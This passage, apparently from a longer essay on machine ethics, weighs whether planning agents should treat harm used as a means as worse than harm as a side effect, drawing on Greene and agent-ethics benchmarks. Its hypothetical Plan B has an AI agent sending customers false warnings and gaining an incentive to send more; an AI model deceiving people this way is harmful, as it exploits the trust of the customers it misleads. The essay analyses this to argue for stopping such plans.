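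Anthropic's guidance for its Claude models, which *Constitutional adapters* (2026) reproduces, tells the model to weigh how likely, severe, reversible and widespread a harm is, and whether Claude is the direct cause. These factors apply equally to the noise and the deception, so weighing them could reveal a dangerous version of Plan A that would pass the means test.

### Should an agent judge as people do?

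Even a reliable test would not settle whether an agent should judge harm used as a means to be worse than harm caused as a side effect. Greene (2016), in *Solving the Trolley Problem*, doubts that human judgments should decide this. Personal force strongly affects our judgments, yet few of us think it should. If a friend called from the trolley tracks for advice, we would not say that the answer depends on whether he has to push the man or can use a switch. Greene is also suspicious of the distinction between means and side effects, which may reflect the limits of our minds rather than a deep moral truth.

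In *Moral Tribes*, Greene suggests that an automatic alarm in the mind may check our plans for violence but follow only the chain of events that leads from the act to the goal. It misses side effects because they branch off from this chain and there are too many to follow. On this account, harm as a means feels worse than harm as a side effect because we notice it more. A planning agent that can list the side effects of its plan doesn't need to overlook them in the same way.

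The argument is stronger against personal force than against the means principle. Explaining how people came to draw a distinction does not show that the distinction is unimportant, and many philosophers who have considered the means principle carefully still accept it. Greene also mentions some nonviolent actions, such as damaging property or unfairly raising the price of a cancer drug, that people judge less harshly when the harm is indirect and a side effect. An alarm for physical violence explains these judgments poorly. Greene thinks Cushman's and Crockett's learning theories are the most promising explanation of such results.

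Defenders of the means principle reply that using people wrongs them in a way that burdening them does not. The residents in Plan A can complain that they are burdened for other people's benefit. The customers in Plan B can make the same complaint and add that the company benefited by exploiting their trust. But the principle needs exceptions for cases such as surgery, where a doctor may have to amputate a patient's leg to save the patient's life.

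Plan B is not a clean example of this wrong, because it also involves lying. Someone who rejected the means principle could still condemn the plan for the lie. *Towards Contrastive Explanations for Comparing the Ethics of Plans* (2020) describes a program that explains its verdicts on plans, and in one example its only explanation is that lying is bad. The two versions of the power surge are a better test of whether using somebody's property matters in itself, because the agent burns out the same computer with the same command in both.

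If developers avoided the philosophical question by training agents to match human verdicts, the agents would also copy the parts of human judgment that Greene criticises. *MoralityGym* (2026), a benchmark for agents, includes a ranking based partly on research into Greene's dual-process theory. The ranking puts avoiding "personal" harm to humans above minimising the number of humans harmed. An agent that followed it would let more people come to harm to avoid harming one person directly.

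Matching human judgments would have a different drawback for most software, such as a delivery agent, which has no physical contact with people. The human preference for harm as a side effect over harm as a means is less than half as strong without physical contact, so an agent that learned it accurately would object only slightly more to using people than to harming them as a side effect. That objection is too weak if using people is a serious wrong, and if Greene is right, the agent doesn't need the preference at all.

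There is also a practical reason to look for harm as a means, whoever is right. An agent that needs a harm has a reason to make sure it happens. If only 20 customers cancel, the agent following Plan B has a reason to send more false warnings, or more alarming ones. If the vans are quieter than expected, the agent following Plan A has no reason to make them louder. Ward and colleagues prove a related result, that an agent can intend an outcome only if its decision can affect the outcome and the outcome can affect what it values. These are also the conditions for an incentive to control the outcome. A company could therefore let its agent carry out Plan A after checking the amount of noise, but stop any plan that gives the agent a reason to keep deceiving customers.
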